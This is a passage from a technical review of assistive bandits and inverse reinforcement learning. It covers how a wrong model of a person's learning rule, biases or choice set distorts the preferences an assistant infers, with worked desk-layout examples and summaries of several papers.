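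A noisy expert usually returns to the best arm immediately after a slip, even if no one has tried the other arms. This assistant would not have seen such a return in training, so it could respond in almost any way. Thompson samplers and win-stay-lose-shift learners also return to dropped arms, and both do worse with the assistant. But the upper-credible-limit learner returns to dropped arms too and does better with the assistant, so this explanation is also incomplete.

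The training itself is probably part of the problem, since the Gittins learner loses 0.71 even with the matching assistant. In the assistant-first arrangement of Chan's thesis, the assistant can let the person choose with a single action, and the one trained for this learner did little else. In the main arrangement, the network can follow the person only by reproducing whichever of four arms they propose, and it samples its pull from its output probabilities. If it departs from a good proposal in only 3 or 4 per cent of rounds, the loss is roughly 0.7.

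The table also gives a minimum for the training error of the other assistants, because a perfectly trained assistant would do at least as well as any other in its row. The matching assistant falls short of the best result in its row by 0.06 for the Thompson sampler and 0.08 for the upper-credible-limit learner, though chance could explain gaps this small even over 100,000 runs. The win-stay-lose-shift assistant falls short of the optimum by about 0.3, and the expert's assistant by at most 0.04. The epsilon-greedy assistant's training error can't be checked in either way, because no other assistant in its row comes close and its optimum is unknown.

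The Gittins column therefore mixes the effects of a wrong rule and a poorly trained network. Excluding that column leaves 16 pairings with a wrong learning rule. Fifteen of them do better than the expert assumption, which strengthens that claim, but only eight do better than giving no help.

### An earlier cross-test

Chan had earlier run a smaller version for the thesis, with 15 rounds and the assistant going first. It uses a knowledge-gradient learner instead of the upper-credible-limit learner. For each arm, this learner adds the estimated reward to the value of what one more pull would teach them, then picks the arm with the highest total. The table shows the change in average score compared with no help, calculated from the averages in the thesis.

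| Who is choosing | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Knowledge gradient | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy learner | +0.23 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift learner | +0.97 | +1.46 | +1.09 | +1.47 |
| Knowledge-gradient learner | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| Thompson sampler | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Gittins index learner | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

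Chan states that the person and assistant together outperform the person alone in more than half of the cases. This is true of 11 of the 20 cases, but in four of those the assistant was trained and tested on the same learning rule. In the 16 cases where the rules differed, the results were better than with no help in seven, worse in seven and no different in two. Several of these changes are too small to distinguish from zero.

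Some patterns appear in both cross-tests. The matching assistant is the only one that clearly helps the epsilon-greedy learner, which does worse with the assistant trained for Thompson sampling than it does alone. The win-stay-lose-shift learner and the Thompson sampler gain from every assistant trained for another suboptimal rule, and the Gittins learner gains from none.

When the assistant goes first, the assistant trained for Thompson sampling helps a win-stay-lose-shift learner as much as the matching assistant does. In the main arrangement it adds only 0.80, compared with 3.75 for the matching assistant. There, the matching assistant can read every reward without giving anything up, which it cannot do when it goes first. The order of the Gittins learner's losses also changes with the arrangement. The win-stay-lose-shift assistant hurts that learner most in the thesis and least in the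 later table, so explanations based on this row need caution.

The two cross-tests share an author and a training method, so the thesis is not an independent replication. No other group appears to have repeated either test. Chan and colleagues planned to look for classes of learners that a single assistant could help, but no such study seems to have followed. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan also mentions experiments in small gridworlds, but these date from before the project narrowed to bandits and are not a cross-test in a new setting.

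### Advice to real people

The nearest evidence from people comes from an experiment with a different form of help. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people played a six-armed bandit for 30 rounds at a time. Four programs, which also saw the rewards, took turns as adviser. The person named a choice, the program suggested an arm, and the person could then pick any arm.

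Two of the advisers were epsilon-greedy, one with ε = 0.1 and one with ε = 0.9. The third used an upper-confidence-bound rule, and the fourth used the same rule with a bonus for uncertainty that shrank to zero by the last round. People playing alone had an average regret of 23. On their own, the two upper-confidence-bound advisers had regrets of 23 and 22, and the two epsilon-greedy advisers had regrets of 36 and 40.

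How well a program played alone did not determine how much it helped people. The two upper-confidence-bound programs differed by 1 point when playing alone, but people did 6 points better with the one whose bonus shrank. The epsilon-greedy program with ε = 0.1 did 13 points worse alone than the ordinary upper-confidence-bound program, yet people did about equally well with either.

Pandya and colleagues suggest that people do best with a program that explores the way they do. They sorted the players into 21 who tried everything and then settled down, and 31 who kept exploring at a steady rate. In the group that settled down, 57 per cent got their best score with the shrinking-bonus program, which also explores less over time. In the group that kept exploring, only 16 per cent got their best score with that program, while 39 per cent got it with the epsilon-greedy program with ε = 0.1.

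This resembles the matching assistant's advantage in the cross-test, but here the program plays like the person, whereas a trained assistant has practised on a simulation of the person and may play quite differently. The evidence that matching helps is also weak. The researchers formed the groups by hand from the players' unassisted choices, and in the steady group the average regret was about the same with both programs. More people in that group did better with the epsilon-greedy program, but those who did better with the other program gained more.

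People changed their choice to match a suggestion in only about 4 per cent of rounds, but the suggestions altered what they chose later. People took 5.4 rounds on average to pick an arm that the shrinking-bonus program would have suggested, but fewer than two when they had its advice. The simulated learners in Chan and colleagues' cross-test never change their rule in response to the assistant. If real people do, their rule depends partly on the assistant, so even an assistant trained on a perfect model of someone working alone could end up helping a person who learns differently.

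### A learner who avoids risk

In all of these simulations, the learner values each reward at its actual size. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* instead gives the learner the distortions of cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 model of risky choice. With the parameters used in the experiment, a gain of $x$ feels like $\sqrt{x}$ and a loss of the same size like $-2\sqrt{x}$. The learner also distorts probabilities, so that in the standard formula a 1 per cent chance counts as about 8 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as about 59 per cent.

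Suppose one arm always pays 4 points and a riskier arm pays 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5. This learner values the safe arm at √4 = 2 and the risky one at 0.35 × √10, or about 1.1. They would settle on the safe arm, and an assistant that assumed undistorted learning would conclude that the safe arm pays more on average.

To correct for this, the assistant needs more information than in the original assistive bandit. After each pull it sees a label for the reward, such as "small win" or "big win", but not what the reward is worth. It therefore knows how often each arm produces each label. It applies the person's distortion to these frequencies and looks for label values that explain as many of the person's choices as possible. It then reverses the distortion of those values and pulls the arm with the highest true average reward. The assistant has no training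 phase, but it knows the person's exact distortion parameters.

The experiment used two bandits, each with two arms and 300 rounds, and averaged the results over 300 trials. In the bandit where the risky arm was better, an undistorted upper-confidence-bound learner earned 100.4, the risk-averse learner 82.0, and the risk-averse learner with the assistant 84.1. The assistant recovered about 12 per cent of the gap between the two unassisted learners, but the paper reports that this gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.058).

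Where the safe arm was better, the risk-averse learner did best alone, with 161.4. The assistant lowered this to 159.2, and the undistorted learner earned only 155.9. Removing the bias reduced reward because the bias happened to favour the better arm. The significance tests for this bandit cannot all be right, because the difference between the assisted pair and the undistorted learner is reported as not significant (p = 0.90), while another, smaller difference between averages is reported as significant (p = 0.012).

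Even with the correct parameters, the assistant added about as much reward in one bandit as it lost in the other. One reason may be a wrong model of learning. The simulated person follows a version of the upper-confidence-bound rule, and so explores some arms because they are uncertain. But when the assistant fits values to past choices, it assumes that the person picked whichever arm seemed best at the time, as an expert would. The paper leaves the error from exploration to future work. It also does not test an assistant with the wrong distortion parameters, so it does not show how much reward the assistant would lose by misjudging someone's attitude to risk in this setting.

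## How errors in a human model become errors in inferred preferences

In Chan and colleagues' cross-test, assuming the wrong learning rule sometimes did little harm and sometimes made the assistant worse than no help. The test covered only particular pairs of rules, so we can't conclude from it how wrong a human model can be in general before the inferred preferences become useless. The theory of reward inference addresses this question, mostly for people who already know what they want. Its answers depend on how one measures the errors in the model and in the preferences.

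### A tiny bias with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct human model guarantees nearly correct preferences. Their observer describes what a person wants by a list of numbers θ and picks the θ that makes the observed choices most probable. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

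$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $p$ contains the person's actual choice probabilities and $q$ the assumed ones. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows when the model gives too little probability to things the person does. The error in the preferences is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

Their first result, a negative one, is that arbitrarily small errors in the human model can cause large errors in the inferred preferences. For any assumed model, any set of observed choices from a continuous range and any divergence above zero, there is a person whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred preferences is more than half the largest possible. The observed choices are even the ones this person is most likely to make.

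A height-adjustable desk can illustrate the paper's bandit example. Suppose someone likes a low desk but is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a height in a tiny range just below the maximum. The model gives that range so little probability that the person still chooses it only once in a thousand times, and the divergence between the model and the person's actual behavior is about 0.02. If the observer sees a single choice and it falls in that range, it concludes that the person likes a high desk.

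Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the construction puts the bias exactly where the data are. More data would also help, because in a long record 999 of every 1,000 choices would come from the rest of the range and reflect the taste for a low desk.

### When small errors stay small

Their second result is positive. Write $\pi^*$ for the person's actual policy, $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed one, $\theta^*$ for the true preferences and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. If both policies are strongly log-concave in θ, then

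$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;E_s\!\left[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right].$$

The average on the right covers only the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as θ changes.

With unlimited data, the assumed model at the true θ fits the person's choices worse than a perfect model would, by exactly the divergence. Even at the inferred θ, where it fits best, the assumed model fits no better than a perfect model, so its fit there exceeds its fit at the true θ by at most the divergence. Strong log-concavity means that a θ at distance $x$ from the inferred θ fits worse by at least $cx^2/2$. For the true θ, $cx^2/2$ is therefore at most the divergence, which limits how far it can be from the inferred θ.

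The bound on the squared error is linear in the divergence, so designers have to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the largest error the bound allows.

The condition roughly means that an option that has become less attractive as θ rises cannot become more attractive again as θ rises further. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla and would not switch to vanilla if chocolate got better. But they also describe a three-by-three gridworld that breaks the condition, where going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

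They also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these bounds are very loose. For a person with $|A|$ possible actions, rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ and a discount factor $\gamma^*$ that the observer takes to be $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

With five actions and a top reward of 3, as in their gridworlds, mistaking 0.97 for 0.98 would allow a divergence of 500, a limit so loose that it rules out almost nothing. The evidence that errors in inferred preferences stay proportionate to errors in the human model in practice therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

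In the gridworlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1. Lava lay along the way, and 30 per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated how often this happened, and others undervalued later rewards. Hong and colleagues also used the video game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer where the player was trying to land. The simulated players misjudged their engines or had stopped training early. In all these tests, the error in the inferred preferences grew at most in proportion to the divergence.

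In a test with real behaviour, ten people played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all the players' games and treated it as the true human policy. They then started with an assumed policy that was nearly optimal and mixed in more and more of the imitation policy. As they did, the error in the inferred landing site fell.

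This result is encouraging, but it tests only one kind of error in the human model, because mixing in the true policy moves the model straight towards the truth. Designers who correct one bias may leave another in place, and their model may then fit the human's behaviour better without making the inferred preferences more accurate.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which kinds of error in a behavioural model still allow the reward function to be inferred correctly, rather than how large an error can be. They treat a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies. Suppose the observer assumes the function $f$, but the person follows a different function $g$ and has the true reward function $R^*$. With unlimited data, the observer learns the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for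 a reward function $R$ that satisfies $f(R) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $R$ is equivalent to $R^*$, whatever $R^*$ may be. They also require that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces, and that the observer would infer a reward function equivalent to $R^*$ if the person did follow $f$.

Two reward functions may count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The difference matters for the three desk layouts, whose true values are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.7 for C. A noisy expert with ε = 0.1 picks C 93.3 per cent of the time, and A and B 3.3 per cent of the time each.

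An observer that assumes the person behaves optimally treats every layout they use as one of the best, so it concludes that all three are equally good. Skalse and Abate prove that this optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, even by the weaker standard. Its conclusions depend only on which actions the person takes, and any change in that set of actions changes the conclusions.

The Boltzmann-rational model does better, correctly identifying C as the best layout because C is the most frequent choice. It finds the optimal policies of anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the optimal actions most often. By the stricter standard, it is robust only to a wrong value of the rationality parameter β, which in a bandit scales all the inferred gaps by the same factor. With β = 10, the observer in the desk example infers that A and B are both 0.33 worse than C,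 although the true gaps are 0.2 and 0.4. If C became unavailable, the observer would have no reason to prefer A to B. A third standard model, in which people trade reward against variety in their actions, falls between the other two.

The theorem that lets a Boltzmann observer identify the best action despite an expert's slips requires that action to be the most frequent, and a learner with mistaken beliefs can easily violate this condition. On the fifth day at the desk, the epsilon-greedy learner picks A 93 per cent of the time, although C is best. A Boltzmann observer that saw only this behaviour would conclude that A is best.

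### Near-ties and wrong discount factors

In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to similar preferences, but left the question for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they study it using a distance between reward functions that ranges from 0 to 1. Two functions rank all policies in the same order at 0 and in opposite orders at 1, and unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart.

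A model of human behaviour is continuous if small changes in rewards produce small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model. It can be proved that no continuous model guarantees a distance below 1 between the inferred and true reward functions when the person's policy may differ even slightly from the one the model predicts. The optimality model cannot guarantee a small distance even when it is correct, because reward functions that rank policies differently can share the same optimal policy.

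Suppose one person values layout A at 0.501 and layout C at 0.499, and another reverses these values. With β = 10, the first picks A 50.5 per cent of the time and the second 49.5 per cent. An error of one percentage point in the model can therefore make either person look like the other, even though the distance between their preferences is 1. Excluding people with very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because only the difference between the two values has to be small.

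But the loss from this mistake is only 0.002 a day. The distance is still at its maximum because preferences are rescaled to the same strength before they are compared. Skalse and Abate justify this by proving that their distance limits the worst possible loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, but that gap is tiny for someone who is almost indifferent.

Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use because it doesn't reliably reflect differences in preferences. Doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences unchanged but may produce a large distance, while the distance between the reward functions of two nearly indifferent people with opposite preferences is very small. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function and leave open when strong log-concavity holds.

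The two results are compatible, since a small error in values can reverse a close ranking. Which result matters more depends on how the assistant will use the preferences. Misranking two nearly equal layouts is harmless when the assistant is choosing today's desk layout. The ranking may matter more if the assistant will use the inferred rewards in a new environment, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small disagreements.

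A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an observer to infer the wrong preferences. Suppose rearranging their office would lose someone 89.5 points today and gain them 100 points tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.89, tomorrow's gain is worth 89 points to them today, so they leave the office alone. An observer that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 would value the gain at 90 points and expect them to rearrange the office. To explain why they don't, the observer has to conclude that they would lose more or gain less than they really would.

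No matter how close the two discount factors are, some costs and benefits will be balanced closely enough for the difference to cause such a reversal. Skalse and Abate prove that a mistaken discount factor, or a mistaken belief about where actions lead, can produce a distance of at least 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next. These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that designers who know enough about what the person could want may be able to rule them out.

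In a bandit, an expert's discount factor doesn't affect their choices, because today's pull doesn't change the arms available tomorrow. A Gittins learner's discount factor does affect their choices, because each pull changes what they know.

### Mistaking a plain choice for a message

In the paperclip example, a person made one paperclip and one staple to show an assistant that they were nearly indifferent between the two. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe such a person as pedagogic and someone who simply pursues their objective as literal. An assistant can mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one, or the reverse. One of these mistakes may do more harm, even though they seem symmetrical.

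Suppose an assistant wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed, and sees someone take the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal person uses either route equally often, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, an assistant that expects a literal person now assigns a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed. One that expects a pedagogic person rules it out. If the person was literal, the second assistant should not be certain, because the person may have chosen the pavement at random.

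Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for all games in which the human and the assistant receive the same payoff $U$. Let $H_L$ be a literal human and $R_L$ the best assistant for them. Let $H_P$ be a pedagogic human, who does at least as well with $R_L$ as the literal human does, and $R_P$ the best assistant for the pedagogic human. Then

$$U(H_P,R_P) \ge U(H_P,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_P).$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each assistant is the best one for the type of human it assumes. The middle one holds because, when paired with $R_L$, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human. So mistaking a pedagogic human for a literal one never leads to a worse result than mistaking a literal human for a pedagogic one.

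Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is more robust, but the ranking alone doesn't justify choosing the literal assistant. Part of the difference in payoffs comes from the human, because a pedagogic person is easier to understand. Suppose the four payoffs, in the order above, are 1.0, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. With a pedagogic human, the literal assistant then gets 0.3 less than the pedagogic assistant would, while with a literal human, the pedagogic assistant gets only 0.05 less than the literal assistant would. These payoffs satisfy the theorem, but the pedagogic assistant is the better choice if both kinds of people are equally common.

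Human data provide stronger support for the literal assistant. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a gridworld with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. Each assistant had to infer which of eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic assistant did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. When people were trying to teach, the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pedagogic one, but the difference was not significant.

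One reason is that not all the teachers taught as the model predicted. The pedagogic model fit only 70 per cent of them better, whereas the literal model fit 89.7 per cent of the people who were not teaching better. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pedagogic assistant's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal assistant. The pedagogic assistant would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

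Making the model predict people better did not help. Milli and Dragan show why with an example of two possible preferences and three actions. Two of the actions occur under only one preference each, so they reveal it under either of the models they compare. Only the third action is ambiguous, and a model needs to get its relative probabilities right to infer well. One model makes nine observed choices four times as probable as the other does, because it predicts the revealing actions better. But it treats the ambiguous action as equally likely under both preferences, and so gives the nine correct preferences a joint probability of 1/8, compared with 4/27 for the other model. (The paper prints 8/81 instead of 4/27, which would reverse the conclusion, but its own tables give 4/27.)

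*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* disputes the case against interpreting a person's actions as teaching. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. The next step required for the shape the person wants is also one of two sensible steps towards the other shape. If the robot interprets this step literally and initially gives the person's shape a probability of 0.3, it raises that probability only to 0.46, however rational it assumes the person is. It then builds the wrong shape, and no move by the person can prevent this. A robot that expects the person to teach can recognise the step as a signal of which shape they want.

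This is a limit of the literal reading, but the example depends on the person knowing which shape they want. Someone trying out desk layouts has no settled preference to convey. If they try C out of curiosity, an assistant that expects teaching may mistake this for a deliberate message that they want C.

### Options the person never considered

An observer may also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. An observer that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

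Some errors about which options a person had do no harm on average. Suppose the person would choose the same option from either of two sets, and the observer is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then zero, because the loss from each harmful mistake equals the gain from the reverse mistake. This result does not cover an assistant that consistently errs in one direction. In their simulations, assuming too few options tended to make the observer overconfident, and assuming too many made it underconfident when both sets contained the best option.

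The worst results came when each choice set contained options that the other lacked and the best option was only in the observer's. The largest losses were then about ten times the largest in the related cases. In most trials, though, a wrong choice set did not change the final behaviour, so the averages reflect a few very bad cases.

In a separate example, a small oversight led an observer to infer the wrong preferences. A simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal. They overlooked a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so they demonstrated a long route through the lava. The observer assumed that they had considered the safe route and rejected it. Acting on the inferred preferences lowered the score by 0.67 points, in an environment where reaching the goal earned 2.

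This error is especially likely when the person is still learning. They may never have thought of putting the monitor in the middle, or may not know that the desk can be raised. If the assistant assumes they have rejected every layout they haven't used, it will count the best layout as one of the worst and never suggest it.

### Preferences and the way people pursue them

Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that an observer who knows how a person is irrational can infer that person's rewards better than an optimal person's. A bias can reveal differences between reward functions that don't show in optimal behaviour, as with some of Giles and Chan's learners.

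Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same study found large errors when the observer had the wrong model, and smaller ones as the model improved. In these cases, the wrong model caused more error than the human's irrationality, which could even help once the observer understood it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that an observer cannot work out both a person's preferences and their irrationality from their choices without further assumptions. As Skalse and Abate explain, they proved that some useless explanations always remain, even if the observer looks for the simplest combination of preferences and decision procedure. For example, a person who always picks A may like A and choose well, dislike A and always choose what they like least, or have no preference and follow a habit. All three explanations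 fit every choice, and the first two are about equally simple, because the second reverses both the preferences and the decision procedure of the first.

The same problem arises in the bandit. Suppose a win-stay-lose-shift learner faces arms with success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. The learner repeats each arm with those probabilities and otherwise switches at random. A learner with the opposite rule, win-shift-lose-stay, would repeat the arms equally often if the success rates were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The two learners produce the same sequences of pulls with the same probabilities, so an observer watching their pulls can never tell them apart, even though the best arm for one is the worst for the other.

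An observer can rule out the reversed explanation by assuming that people do at least somewhat better than chance. The theorem about the Boltzmann model relies on a similar assumption, that the best actions are the most frequent. Hadfield-Menell's argument for preferring win-stay-lose-shift to its opposite also depends on assuming that the person wants good results. These assumptions are plausible, but the observer cannot confirm them from the choices alone.

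Knowing that someone wants good results doesn't tell the assistant whether they left a layout because they disliked it or because they wanted to try another. Researchers can try to learn a person's decision procedure from other tasks, but Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and found it difficult without prior knowledge. Skalse and Abate suggest combining observed behaviour with other kinds of data. At the desk, for example, the assistant could ask the person how the day went.

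### What changes when the person is learning

These theorems mostly assume a fixed policy for each reward function, whereas a learner's choices also depend on past experience. In principle, the theory could treat the learner's record of successes and failures as part of the situation, which would make their learning rule a fixed policy. But the theorems assume that the observer knows the situation in which the person made each choice, and in the assistive bandit the learner's record is hidden. The Lunar Lander players who had stopped training early do not show what happens when a person is still learning, because their policies stayed the same throughout the test.

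The problem with near-ties occurs with every learning rule. For any fixed number of rounds, the probability of a sequence of pulls is a sum of products of success and failure rates, weighted by the learner's choice probabilities, so it changes smoothly with the arm values even if the rule switches abruptly. Two learners who use the same rule and have nearly the same arm values will therefore behave almost identically, even if they prefer different arms. An assistant with a slightly wrong model of the learner can mistake one for the other, although, as before, this mistake loses little reward.

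The guarantee from Hong and colleagues is harder to transfer because it requires the probability of the observed choices to change with every part of θ. If a learner has not yet tried layout C, their choices so far do not depend on how much they would like it. The constant $c$ is then zero, and the bound on the error is infinite. Even with a perfect model of the learner, an observer cannot infer a preference that has not yet affected the learner's behaviour. An observer that assumes the learner is an expert may still report a confident estimate of their preference for C.

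The assistant's actions can also affect how wrong its model is. The bound averages the divergence over the situations a person meets, and for a learner these depend on what the assistant sets up. Suppose the person learns by Thompson sampling, but the assistant assumes an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1. After long experience with the three layouts, the person picks C almost every time, while the model predicts C 93 per cent of the time. The divergence is only about 0.07, so designers who check the model against this behaviour may think it is accurate.

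Suppose the assistant then offers a fourth layout, D, which the person has never tried. The person has a flat belief about D and a settled estimate of 0.7 for C, and picks D 30 per cent of the time. The model predicts 2.5 per cent, and the divergence rises to about 0.55. The person's tastes and learning rule haven't changed, but the assistant has made its model eight times less accurate by giving them something new to learn about.

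## Assistants that do not rely on one learning rule

An assistant built around one learning rule can make its model of the person less accurate just by offering them something new. Designers could assume less about how the person learns, or have the assistant work out the rule while it helps. They could also train it with many kinds of learner, or have it keep the person's options open instead of trying to infer rewards.

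### Assuming only that the person learns

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the person is a no-regret learner, which restricts the person's results but not how the person chooses. An observer watches the person's choices and re-estimates the reward function in every round. Its total error is the sum of its errors over all rounds, and the researchers measure each error in three ways. In the table's example, layouts A, B and C are worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the observer estimates them at 0, 0 and 1, and β is 10.

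| Measure | What counts as the error in one round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | The reward lost by picking the option that the estimate ranks first | 0 |
| KL distance | The divergence between the choices of a Boltzmann-rational person with the estimated values and one with the true values | 0.14 |
| Norm distance | The largest error in the value of any option | 0.5 |

A simple observer is enough for the best-response distance. In each round, it gives a value of 1 to the learner's previous choice and 0 to every other option. This ranks the previous choice first, so the observer's loss in each round equals the learner's loss in the round before. The first round has no previous choice and adds at most 1 to the observer's error, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the learner's regret is at most $f(T)$, the observer's total error is therefore at most $1 + f(T)$.

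This argument works for any learner, good or bad. If an epsilon-greedy person loses 0.02 a day, the observer's error also grows by 0.02 a day. The no-regret assumption only ensures that the average error goes to zero. The guarantee is also modest, because the observer does only about as well as the person, which an assistant can achieve by pulling whatever the person proposes.

Keeping the other two distances small requires knowing more than which option is best, and no observer can do it for every no-regret learner. The proof considers someone who uses layout C every day. They may value C at 1 and the other two layouts at 0, or value all three at one third. Using C every day is optimal in both cases, so the observer sees the same choices and makes the same estimates. The two possible values of C are 0.67 apart, so in at least one case the observer's average error is 0.33 or more, however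 long it watches.

The same result holds for Guo and colleagues' explore-then-commit learner, which is more realistic than someone who never tries a second layout. The missing values matter if the assistant has to help in a new situation. For example, if C breaks, knowing that C was best doesn't help the assistant choose between A and B.

To recover all the values, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational learner whose estimates approach the truth. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and finds the values that would produce those shares. If β is 10 and someone has used C on 80 days, A on 15 and B on 5, the observer estimates that C's value exceeds A's by ln(80/15)/10 = 0.17 and B's by ln(80/5)/10 = 0.28.

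If the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's provably does too, apart from a logarithmic factor. However, the bound divides by the share of the least-used option, and with the true values above, a Boltzmann-rational person would choose B only 1.6 per cent of the time. On day 10,000, the part of the bound that covers errors from counting is still 0.67 at 95 per cent confidence, which is more than the largest gap between layouts, 0.4. The actual counting error would usually be nearer 0.01, so the method may work much better than its guarantee. The method also needs the correct β and a person who keeps making mistakes. With β fixed at 10, this person keeps losing 0.03 a day, so they are not a no-regret learner.

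None of these results covers an observer that acts. If the simple observer took control of the desk and set up whichever layout was in use the day before, the first layout would never change. If it set up the person's previous proposal instead, the person would see the results of that proposal rather than the one they had just made, and their regret bound might no longer hold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what an observer could gain by acting through the learner, as in the assistive bandit. Proposition 2 covers an assistant that acts, but only if the person favours the option with the best record.

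### Working out the rule while helping

An assistant can treat the learning rule as one more unknown. Write $\rho$ for a candidate rule and $H_\rho$ for the probability that it gives to a proposal after a given history. After the proposal in round $t$, the joint posterior over rules and arm values is

$$P(\rho,\mu \mid \text{proposals and pulls}) \;\propto\; P(\rho)\,P(\mu) \sum_{r_1,\ldots,r_{t-1}} \prod_{s=1}^{t} H_\rho(h_s \mid a_1,r_1,\ldots,a_{s-1},r_{s-1}) \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} \mu_{a_s}^{r_s}(1-\mu_{a_s})^{1-r_s}.$$

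The formula has no factor for the assistant's own pulls because they depend only on what the assistant has already seen and are therefore equally likely under every learning rule.

Suppose a person has two new layouts, A and B, and their assistant gives equal probability to win-stay-lose-shift and to epsilon-greedy learning with ε = 0.1. The assistant sets up A on Monday, and the person proposes A on Tuesday. As in the inverse bandit, this proposal means that Monday certainly went well if the person follows win-stay-lose-shift, and that the odds are 19 to 1 that it did if they follow epsilon-greedy. Both rules gave the proposal an overall probability of one half, so the assistant can't learn from it which rule the person follows, even though it learns a lot about how Monday went.

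The assistant now sets up B on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the person proposes A again. A win-stay-lose-shift learner would do this only if Tuesday went badly, which had a probability of 0.5. An epsilon-greedy learner who had a good Monday would propose A with probability 0.95 after a bad Tuesday and 0.5 after a good one, because A and B would then have equal records. The average is 0.725, or 0.275 if Monday was bad. Multiplying each probability in the second column below by the matching figure and rescaling gives the third column.

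| Rule and Monday's result | At the start | After Tuesday's proposal | After Wednesday's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift, good | 25% | 50% | 41.6% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift, bad | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, good | 25% | 47.5% | 57.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, bad | 25% | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The assistant now considers epsilon-greedy slightly more likely. It estimates B's success rate at 0.40, between the 0.33 it would infer if it were sure of win-stay-lose-shift and the 0.45 if it were sure of epsilon-greedy. It can therefore help without settling on a rule, but its uncertainty about the rule makes it more cautious about B.

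An assistant that acts can also run experiments to find out which learning rule a person follows. Suppose that after long use the person and the assistant both know that A gives a good day half the time and C 70 per cent of the time, and the assistant sets up A. A win-stay-lose-shift learner asks for A again half the time, but an epsilon-greedy learner does so only 5 per cent of the time. One repeated request for A therefore multiplies the odds that the person follows win-stay-lose-shift by ten. A request for C multiplies the odds of epsilon-greedy by only 1.9, but five in a row multiply them by about 25. Each trial gives the person 0.2 fewer good days on average than C would, which adds up to one good day over five trials.

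However, no experiment can separate win-stay-lose-shift from the opposite rule. If these two are the only candidates and equally likely, an assistant that starts from flat beliefs will keep estimating every layout at 0.5 forever. A longer list of candidates protects the assistant against a missing rule but can leave it with less information than a shorter list would.

### Learning the model of the person from data

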